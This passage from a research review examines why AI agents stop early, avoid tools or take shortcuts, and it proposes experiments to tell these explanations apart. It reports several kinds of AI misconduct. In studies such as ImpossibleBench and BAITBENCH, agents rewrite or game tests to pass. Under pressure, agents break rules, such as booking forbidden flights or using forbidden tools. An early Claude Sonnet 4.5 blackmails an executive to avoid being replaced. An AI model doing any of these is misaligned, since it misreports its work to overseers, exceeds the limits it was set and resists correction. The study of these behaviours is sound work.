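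Igbinedion and colleagues attribute the refusals to bad estimates. Models that expressed the worry overestimated the length of their answers by 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%. But the researchers asked models to estimate the length of an answer they had already given, so the overestimate may not have come before the refusal. It is also too small to explain the refusals on its own. If a model overestimated a 26,000-token solution for ten disks by 24%, the total would still be only half of its limit. The model must also have been wrong about the limit or had some other reason to stop.

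An effort cost doesn't fit these results well either, because an agent trying to save effort should write less. After Igbinedion and colleagues controlled for the model and the number of disks, correct answers with the worry were 54% longer than those without it. On a second task, finding paths through a grid, answers with the worry were shorter, so the pattern is not consistent.

Igbinedion and colleagues then trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning that correctly solved puzzles with an even number of disks and did not express this worry. On seven-disk puzzles, the share of answers that expressed the worry fell from 63% to 34%. The worry was unfounded, since writing out a seven-disk solution takes fewer than 2,000 tokens. Accuracy on five-disk puzzles rose from 77% to 83%, but it fell to 47% when the training examples included correct solutions that expressed the worry. The automatic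 judge was unreliable, disagreeing with human annotators on about a fifth of the reasoning they checked. Still, a small amount of training would be unlikely to nearly halve the worry if it reflected a fixed limit of the model.

### Current models and a true warning

Recent models still differ in how they respond when they run low on context. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, gave four models a tool for compacting their own history, a usage indicator, and a warning when space ran low. On tasks with a 64,000-token limit, Claude Opus 5.5 usually responded to the warning by giving its final answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually compacted their history and kept working.

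The warning was true, unlike Sonnet 4.5's estimates. Opus 5.5 may have been wrong to finish when it could have made more room by compacting. It compacted in 4% of tasks, compared with 42–53% for the other models, and at small limits it scored below a version whose harness compacted automatically.

An aversion to compacting doesn't explain this, because the models' late compaction depended heavily on one sentence in their instructions, which told them to consider compacting only once they had used 85% of the space. When Devoto and colleagues removed that sentence, Opus 5.5 compacted regularly, starting at a median of 16% of a 128,000-token limit. Kimi K3's first compaction moved from about 84% to 29% at the same limit.

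Devoto and colleagues suggest that Kimi K3 may try to save tokens because its training penalised overlong runs. But that penalty, on which Lamb and colleagues modelled Gate-Neg, applies only beyond a token budget, so it explains early compaction only if the agent doesn't know where the budget ends. Early compaction also isn't always a mistake. At a limit of 32,000 tokens, Kimi K3 read 41% fewer tokens than under automatic compaction and scored slightly higher, 43% against 41%. At 128,000 tokens and above, without the instruction to wait, it scored about 8 points lower.

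### Unused tool calls

Agents also stop early when they have no information about their budget. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave search agents separate limits on searches and on visits to web pages. Their standard agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, levelled off at 30.7% accuracy on 289 questions about Chinese web pages once the limit reached 30. A second agent, BATS, tracked its remaining budget, kept a plan and checked its answers. Its accuracy rose from 29.8% with a limit of 3 to 37.4% with a limit of 200.

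The standard agent left most of its search budget unused. On a larger set of English questions, it averaged 13.8 searches when it could make 30 and 14.2 when it could make 100. The agent had no running count of its budget, so a change in the limit could hardly affect its decisions. This could explain the similar averages without a constant training penalty, which would also predict a fixed stopping point. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that the agent stopped because it believed it had a good enough answer or was stuck. In terms of the inequality, it overestimated the value of its draft or underestimated the value of going on, and its beliefs about tokens played no part.

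More work raised accuracy. BATS got 24.6% of the English questions right when it used its remaining budget to make new attempts after its first verified answer, up from 18.7% when it stopped there. Whether the work paid is less clear. BATS cost about $1.10 per question, whereas the standard agent cost 10 cents and got 12.6% right. Each additional correct answer therefore cost about $8, and an operator who values a correct answer at less than that should prefer the agent that stops early.

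Information about the budget accounts for only part of the improvement. Adding the budget count to the standard agent raised its accuracy from 31.5% to 32.9% on the Chinese questions and from 12.6% to 14.6% on the English ones. In a separate comparison on the Chinese questions, removing planning and checking from BATS lowered its accuracy from 39.1% to 32.9%. The prompt that introduced the count also gave advice that an agent could follow without weighing costs. It recommended three to five searches at a time while at least 70% of the budget remained, and one search when less than 30% remained.

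The same count corrected the opposite failure in a coding agent running on Gemini 3 Flash. Without the count, and with a limit of 50 tool calls, the agent used 46 on average and solved 36.8% of its tasks, probably because many runs reached the limit before they were finished. With the count, it made about as many calls and solved 55.4%.

### How training teaches agents to avoid tools

Some developers discourage tool calls deliberately. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, start from agents that learned to run Python for elementary arithmetic. The obvious correction is to subtract a fixed amount for each call or to cap the number of calls. However, this also penalises calls on hard questions, where the agent needs them and rarely succeeds, so it may stop exploring them. Chen, Tang and colleagues instead multiply the reward for each attempt by

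$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(k - k_{\min})}$$

Here *d* is the share of attempts at the question that failed, *k* is the number of calls in this attempt, *k*₍min₎ is the fewest calls in any correct attempt, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An attempt with no calls keeps its full reward. If β is set so that one extra call halves the exponential term, a correct answer with one extra call earns 0.55 on a question that 10% of attempts fail and 0.95 on a question that 90% fail. A wrong answer earns zero however many calls it took, so this penalty, like discounting, gives an agent no reason to abandon a hopeless search.

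Agents trained with the penalty made 18–25% fewer calls than agents trained without it, and scored higher. But the calls they dropped were not always on easy questions. A 3-billion-parameter model went from 1.13 to 1.05 calls per problem on school mathematics, and from 1.22 to 0.89 on the much harder AIME 2025. Its accuracy on AIME stayed the same, so it may not have needed those calls, but a penalty aimed at easy questions should have reduced calls more on the school problems. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the comparison is imprecise.

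Agents can also learn to avoid tools even when nobody penalises tool use. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) traces this to how a common algorithm assigns credit. As in Lamb and colleagues' training, the algorithm compares each attempt with the average and gives every token in that attempt the same credit. A good tool call therefore gets negative credit if the agent makes a mistake later.

These credits don't always cancel out. Suppose a correct attempt takes two turns and contains 100 tokens of tool calls, while an incorrect one takes four turns and contains 400. The average reward over the six turns is 1/3, so each token in the correct attempt gets a credit of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each token in the incorrect one gets −1/3. (The algorithm also rescales the credits, which doesn't change their signs.) The tool-call tokens get a total credit of 100 × 2/3 − 400 × 1/3, or about −67, even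 if every call worked. The total is negative whenever incorrect attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than correct ones.

Two other mechanisms make this worse. The algorithm averages over tokens, so long attempts count for more than short ones, and incorrect attempts tend to be longer. In 73.6% of training batches, this weighting turned a positive total for tool calls into a negative one. Agents also tend to retry a tool call after it fails. These retries are more common in attempts that end badly, and even those that repair the error share the negative credit.

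Instead of avoiding tools, a 3-billion-parameter model in one experiment kept using them about as often as before, but fewer of its calls ran successfully, and its accuracy eventually fell below that of a model trained without tools. A smaller model trained with another method, ReTool, drifted towards answering without tools, even as its accuracy in training rose. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* also tests a remedy with several parts, one of which raises the average credit of tool-call tokens to zero whenever it is negative. Removing that part lowered average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 33.2% to 30.3%, which supports the idea that negative credit is harmful.

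### Habits that look like avoidance

Agents may also be right to use tools less as they learn. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), agents that answered questions about images used a tool on about 20% of questions early in training and on about 2% after 80 steps, while their accuracy rose to 59.2%. The decline was correct if they had learned to answer equally well without the tool.

Ruling that out requires looking separately at the questions the model cannot answer alone. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) does this for a tool that enlarges part of an image. After training without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL called the tool much less often, both on questions it could answer alone and on questions it couldn't. An agent that weighed costs and benefits would have kept more of the calls that could help, so this looks like a habit. Qwen3-VL, which already had more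 experience with the tool, changed much less.

Habits can also depend on irrelevant details. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that agents learned to choose tools by superficial cues in the prompt when a cue matched the type of task often enough in training. The effect largely disappeared when the cue matched less than about 80% of the time. An effort cost would not depend on such a cue, because the cue doesn't change the amount of work.

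In other cases the agent still tries to use the tool but fails. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes models whose tool calls shrank during training to an opening marker followed immediately by an end-of-message marker. The harness can't run such a call. The models kept the underlying ability, so a researcher who counted only valid calls would mistake a formatting error for avoidance of the tool.

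### Comparison with human effort avoidance

In the credit example, tool calls lose credit because they are common in failed attempts, not because of how much work they take. Equally long calls would gain credit if they were common in successful attempts. The learned avoidance of tools resembles Hull's law of less work, but a closer human parallel is someone who asks a colleague for help only with the hardest problems, sees most of them go badly, and concludes that asking doesn't help.

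In Kool and colleagues' card experiment, people avoided work itself. Sonnet 4.5's rushing doesn't show that kind of avoidance, and neither do the searches that Liu, Wang and colleagues' agent left unused. An explicit penalty on tool calls comes closer, because it makes the work itself reduce the reward, but an experimenter would still have to show that the trained agent weighs the penalty.

People will also do more demanding work for enough money, as Westbrook and colleagues' participants did. The inequality for the draft program implies the same for an agent with an effort cost, which should continue at lower values of *q* as *V* grows and *c*/*V* shrinks. If the agent only has a wrong estimate of its remaining tokens, higher stakes should make no difference, because multiplying the values of the draft and the finished program by the same factor leaves the threshold at 60%.

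### Observations that would separate the explanations

An experimenter should first make the agent continue and measure whether the additional success is worth the extra resources used. If it isn't, the agent was right to stop. If it is, the following changes would help identify why the agent stopped.

| Change | Effort cost | False belief about resources | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State accurately how many tokens remain and how many the work needs | Still stops early | Continues | Still stops early |
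| State a larger budget but keep the real limit | No change if the cost per token is fixed | Continues | No change, unless the habit depends on the share of the budget used |
| Make success and partial success ten times as valuable | Continues more often | No change | No change |
| Offer two equally reliable routes of different lengths, with ample tokens | Prefers the shorter one | No preference once it knows that tokens are ample | Prefers whichever resembles what training rewarded |
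| Change an irrelevant cue but keep the work the same | No change | No change | May stop at a different point |

Cognition's larger window corresponds to the second change. The result ruled out a fixed cost per token but not a habit of wrapping up when the window seems nearly full. Researchers could test for the habit by telling Sonnet 4.5, truthfully, that it has used 150,000 of its 200,000 tokens and that the remaining work needs 10,000. The model would finish the work if it had only misjudged its space, but would still wrap up if it had the habit.

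## When agents take a shortcut instead of stopping

An agent that is failing at a task can continue, stop, or take a *shortcut*, which is an action that passes the check on the task without accomplishing the task. For example, an agent that can't fix a program might delete the test that the program keeps failing. Researchers usually call this *reward hacking*. A shortcut may not be evidence of an effort cost, even though it often saves work, because an agent with no effort cost may have just as good a reason to take one.

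### The value of each option

Suppose that passing the check is worth *V* to the agent and stopping is worth *s*. Honest work has a chance *p* of passing and an effort cost of *c*. A shortcut passes unless someone detects it, which happens with probability *d* and brings a penalty *F*. Finally, *k* stands for anything else that counts against the shortcut, such as the work it takes or a reluctance to break rules that the agent acquired in training. The three options are worth

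$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Continue:}\quad & pV - c\\
\text{Stop:}\quad & s\\
\text{Shortcut:}\quad & (1-d)V - dF - k
\end{aligned}
$$

If *V* and *F* are both 1, *d* is 20% and *k* is 0.1, the shortcut is worth 0.5. An agent with no effort cost that gains nothing by stopping should then work honestly when *p* is above 50% and take the shortcut when it is below. On an impossible task, honest work and stopping are both worth zero, so the shortcut is the best option. Stopping would be better than the shortcut if stopping were worth 0.6, or if the chance of detection rose to 50%, which would reduce the shortcut's value to −0.1.

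If honest work now has an effort cost of 0.3, the agent should take the shortcut whenever *p* is below 80%. The effort cost changes its choice only when *p* is between 50% and 80%. Below 50%, the agent would take the shortcut even without an effort cost, so a shortcut on an impossible task is weak evidence of one. A shortcut on a task the agent knows it can finish is better evidence, provided the shortcut doesn't also earn a higher score.

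Training often gives agents little reward for stopping. Lamb and colleagues compared ten budget-based rewards, and none gave a failed run more than zero, no matter how promptly the agent ended it.

### Impossible programming tasks

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often agents take shortcuts on tasks they can't complete honestly. They started with 103 self-contained programming puzzles and 349 repairs to real software, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests to contradict the written specification. In one version of each task, a single test expects a wrong value, such as 3 where the specification implies 2. In the other, the tests require two incompatible results. For the software repairs, they discarded any altered tests that passed with either the original correct fix or the unchanged code. A program can pass the remaining tests only by violating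 the specification, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

The instructions told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test. Agents could submit up to ten times and received feedback on failed tests.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software repairs whose tests expected a wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the puzzles whose tests expected a wrong value. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the repairs with contradictory tests. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also used subtler methods. In one run, GPT-5 wrote an error code that counted as equal to any string, so it could match two different strings at once.

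Zhong and colleagues then changed the conditions.

| Change | Tasks (contradictory tests unless stated) | Effect on the cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Puzzles | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%, and o3 from above 85% to 33% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Software repairs | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% |
| Several submissions instead of one | Software repairs | The average over all models rose from 33% to 38% |
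| An option to ask for human help and end the run | Software repairs | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, and o3 from 49% to 12% |
| Hidden tests | Software repairs, both kinds | Almost no cheating |

An effort cost can't explain why the instructions mattered so much on the puzzles, because the puzzles took the same work whichever instructions the agent got. The strict instructions forbade writing code just to get past the tests, which raises *k*. They also told the agent to stop at a faulty test, which may raise *s*.

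The option to ask for help shows more directly how stopping affects cheating. Asking for help ended the run at once, whereas an agent without that option still had to complete a fixed number of turns after it stopped and explained the problem, while the harness kept reporting failed tests. Cheating fell when the option was available. Fewer attempts are unlikely to explain the whole drop, since allowing several submissions instead of one had raised the average cheating rate by only five points. The calculation predicts a drop if the agent values ending the run honestly.

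An effort cost would also lead to a drop in cheating, because asking for help takes the least work. But an agent trying to save effort would also ask for help on the original, solvable tasks, and the option to ask lowered success on those by a relatively small amount. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so either that model placed little value on stopping or it did not see its edits to the tests as cheating.

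Agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy repairs than on impossible versions of hard ones, whereas one would expect the opposite from an agent avoiding work. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even cheating on a hard task requires an agent to spend longer understanding the code.

Two Claude models used as monitors read the records of successful cheating and caught 86–89% of it on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the software repairs. If the agents knew this, the calculation would predict their higher cheating rates on repairs. However, the monitors read the records only afterwards, and the two kinds of task differ in many other ways.

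### Tasks that an agent could do honestly

Shortcuts seem to be rare on ordinary tasks. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a language model judged 2,300 passing attempts and labelled only 17 as reward hacking. An agent with a large effort cost should take shortcuts even when it could succeed without them, so this result is evidence against a large effort cost, at least for tasks where a shortcut was available.

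*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from nearby information. The share of runs in which a model took a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Models with rates near zero took more shortcuts on harder versions of the tasks. Thaman suggests that training suppresses shortcuts only while an honest solution is manageable.

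In Thaman's tasks, difficulty could lower the chance of honest success, *p*, and the calculation predicts more shortcuts as *p* falls. Every task in *ImpossibleBench* was impossible, so difficulty could not change *p*, and its finding that agents cheated more on easier tasks need not conflict with Thaman's. The harder versions of Thaman's tasks probably also took more work, so an effort cost could have contributed to the increase in shortcuts there.

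Frontier agents took shortcuts far more often in *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks on synthetic data with deliberately planted flaws. Seven agents exploited the flaws in 57.1% of runs, and prompts that drew attention to validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid. But the shortcuts inflated the score, so even an agent that was sure to succeed and had no effort cost could gain more from them than from honest work.

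### Desperation and calm in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no shortcuts in Thaman's main comparison, but it does cheat on some impossible tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic examined what happens inside the model when it cheats. The researchers tracked the emotion patterns they had found in the model's internal activity.

In one example, the model had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. Its first solution was correct but too slow. The pattern for desperation was weak during this attempt, rose after each failure and spiked when the model considered cheating. The model then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a fast function that relied on it and would fail on lists without it. The pattern subsided once the function passed the tests.

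The same pattern became active deep into a coding session, when the model noticed how quickly it was using its token budget. According to The Transmitter's essay on the study, *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the model reasoned that it needed to be efficient and continued with the remaining tasks without cheating.

These examples show that the desperation pattern accompanies failure and cheating, but not that it causes cheating. Anthropic found better evidence of causation by artificially strengthening the pattern on a set of similar impossible tasks, which made the model cheat more. Strengthening the pattern for calm made the model cheat less, while weakening it made the model cheat more and write outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening desperation increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes remained composed and methodical.

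The tasks were the same throughout, so the changes in internal activity must have caused the changes in cheating. The natural rise after a failed attempt may have the same effect, but an artificial change could be larger than any in normal use. Each failure also uses tokens and makes success look less likely, so either could have caused the rise in the coding example.

The experiment doesn't show whether the model has an effort cost. Stronger desperation could make passing the tests seem more valuable, make stopping seem worse, or weaken the model's reluctance to break rules. Any of these would make the shortcut more likely without changing *c*.

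Another of Anthropic's experiments makes effort a less likely explanation. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that its company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In scenarios like this one, the model used blackmail 22% of the time. Strengthening desperation raised that rate and strengthening calm lowered it, even though blackmail did not save the model any work on a task.

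Anthropic could test whether desperation raises the effort cost by strengthening desperation while the model chooses between a short and a long route to the same answer, both certain to succeed. If it does, the model should choose the short route more often.

### Urgency and blocked alternatives

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) studies a related choice, in which an agent can reach its goal only by breaking a rule. Jiang and Tang adapted 1,000 tasks from three agent benchmarks and a set of medical scenarios, with low-pressure and high-pressure versions. In one task, the agent has to get a user to Tokyo by 9:00 without booking a flight, but the fastest train arrives five hours too late. The agent refused when the request didn't emphasize urgency, but booked a flight as an exception when it did.

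The table shows how pressure affected the average share of rules agents followed and the share of tasks on which they reached the goal.

| Model | Rules followed, low to high pressure | Goals reached, low to high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% to 32.2% | 13.1% to 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% to 32.8% | 12.2% to 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% to 39.7% | 48.1% to 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% to 46.8% | 66.3% to 58.5% |
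| GPT-4o | 71.1% to 54.5% | 60.9% to 69.0% |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents trade safety for success, but only GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B reached more goals. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule-following fell the most, and it reached fewer goals. The success measure is also ambiguous because it counts a justified refusal of an impossible task as reaching the goal, so it groups agents that broke a rule with agents that were right to stop.

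Asking GPT-4o to check its plan for violations didn't help. Its rule-following fell by 18.0 percentage points under pressure with the check and by 16.6 without it. Jiang and Tang had more success with a separate step that removed urgent language and condensed error messages before the planning model saw them. That step reduced the fall from 22.4 to 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 16.6 to 14.6 for GPT-4o.

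In the Tokyo example, urgency makes arriving on time more valuable and refusing less attractive, but it doesn't change how much work the task takes. The agent also searches all the train routes before booking the flight, so it doesn't break the rule to avoid the search. Other examples change more than the pressure. In a low-pressure medical case, a parent asks for antibiotics for a child with a fever, and refusing may be right. In a high-pressure case, refusing may be wrong because a patient is deteriorating in an isolated place, and the agent overrides a lock to save the patient's life.

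*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) made it almost impossible for agents to stop. The harness gave each agent a safe tool and a forbidden tool, and told it that either would complete the task. The safe tool always returned an error, attributed to a fault the agent couldn't fix. If the agent gave up, the harness sent it a more insistent message and continued the run, through up to 12 levels of pressure. By the end, the models had used the forbidden tool in an average of 46.9% of scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used it in 79.0%.

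Sehwag and colleagues put agents under six kinds of pressure, including scarcity (such as a warning that the agent had only one tool call left), financial losses, threats to the agent's survival and offers of greater authority. All six made agents more likely to use the forbidden tool, so the effect isn't specific to a shortage of resources. But agents that faced more pressure had usually also seen more failures, so the results don't separate the effect of the pressure from the effect of repeated failure.

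The forbidden tool's name also made a large difference. OpenAI's o4-mini used the tool in 15.8% of scenarios when the name sounded harmful and in 59.3% when it sounded harmless. The tool's function, the warnings about it, and the amount of work were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the model judged the action.

Models also work around obstacles in settings that weren't designed to provoke this. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, and in two of them Claude works around a restriction, such as a fee for access to data.

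### Varying the budget, the payoff for stopping and the task

Testing whether a shortage of tokens leads to shortcuts requires changing the budget and nothing else. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) describes an experiment that separates stating a token budget from enforcing it. Agents repair 164 short Python programs. In some conditions the prompt states the budget, and in another the harness enforces a limit that the prompt doesn't mention. A placebo sentence, which states only that the task is one of a batch, controls for the effect of adding any sentence. But the harness hides the tests, and hiding them in *ImpossibleBench* almost eliminated cheating, so this design is better suited to measuring honest performance than shortcuts.

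*Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* describes a small test in which Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly when the prompt stated a budget of 500 tokens. This is weak evidence that a stated limit doesn't always cause shortcuts.

A better experiment would independently vary the stated budget, the payoff for stopping and whether the task is possible. The tasks could be software repairs that take about 10,000 tokens, with tests that the agent can see and edit. In half of them, one test would contradict the specification. The prompt would recommend a budget of either 20,000 or 200,000 tokens, but the harness would enforce the same higher limit in every run, so agents with the smaller budget would have just as many opportunities to cheat.

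Passing would earn 1 point. Honestly reporting that it was stopping would earn the agent 0 or 0.6 points and end the run immediately. Suppose the agent has no effort cost, knows whether the task is possible and values the shortcut at 0.5, as in the earlier calculation. It should then choose as follows.

| Task | Stopping earns 0 | Stopping earns 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible, with a 90% chance of honest success | Works honestly | Works honestly |
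| Impossible | Takes the shortcut | Stops |

The size of the budget should make no difference, because even the smaller one is twice what an honest repair needs. If agents with the smaller budget took more shortcuts on possible tasks, they might have wrongly believed they were running out of tokens. The experimenter could check by asking a copy of the agent how many more tokens the repair would take. If the agents took more shortcuts only on impossible tasks, a wrong estimate probably wouldn't explain it, because no number of tokens would make honest success possible. Being told they had a smaller budget might instead have made them less reluctant to cheat.

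Points that exist only in the prompt may not affect how agents behave. In that case, the experimenter could vary whether an honest report ends the run, since this had a large effect on GPT-5 and o3.

To measure an effort cost, the experimenter would also have to vary the amount of honest work while keeping the chance of success the same. One task could be to read and label ten records, and another to read and label 200, with a generous budget for both. If the chance of success is 90% on both, an agent with no effort cost should do both honestly. Suppose instead that labelling has an effort cost of 0.05 on the short task and 0.45 on the long one. Honest work is then worth 0.85 on the short task and 0.45 on the long one, so when stopping earns nothing, the agent should take the shortcut only on the long task.

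*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) has a good method for scoring the impossible tasks. It tested five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, under no pressure, after repeated failures, and under a threat of shutdown. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. A run counted as cheating if the agent edited the test file, or if its final program passed the contradictory test after the original tests were restored. The study also recorded whether the agent's report mentioned the conflict. This matters because an agent that alters a faulty test and says so gives the operator much of the information that an honest stop would.

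Experimenters who can record a model's internal activity could use the same design to find out what triggers the desperation pattern. If token use triggers it, the pattern should be stronger under the smaller budget even before the first failure. If repeated failure triggers it, the pattern should rise on impossible tasks under either budget.
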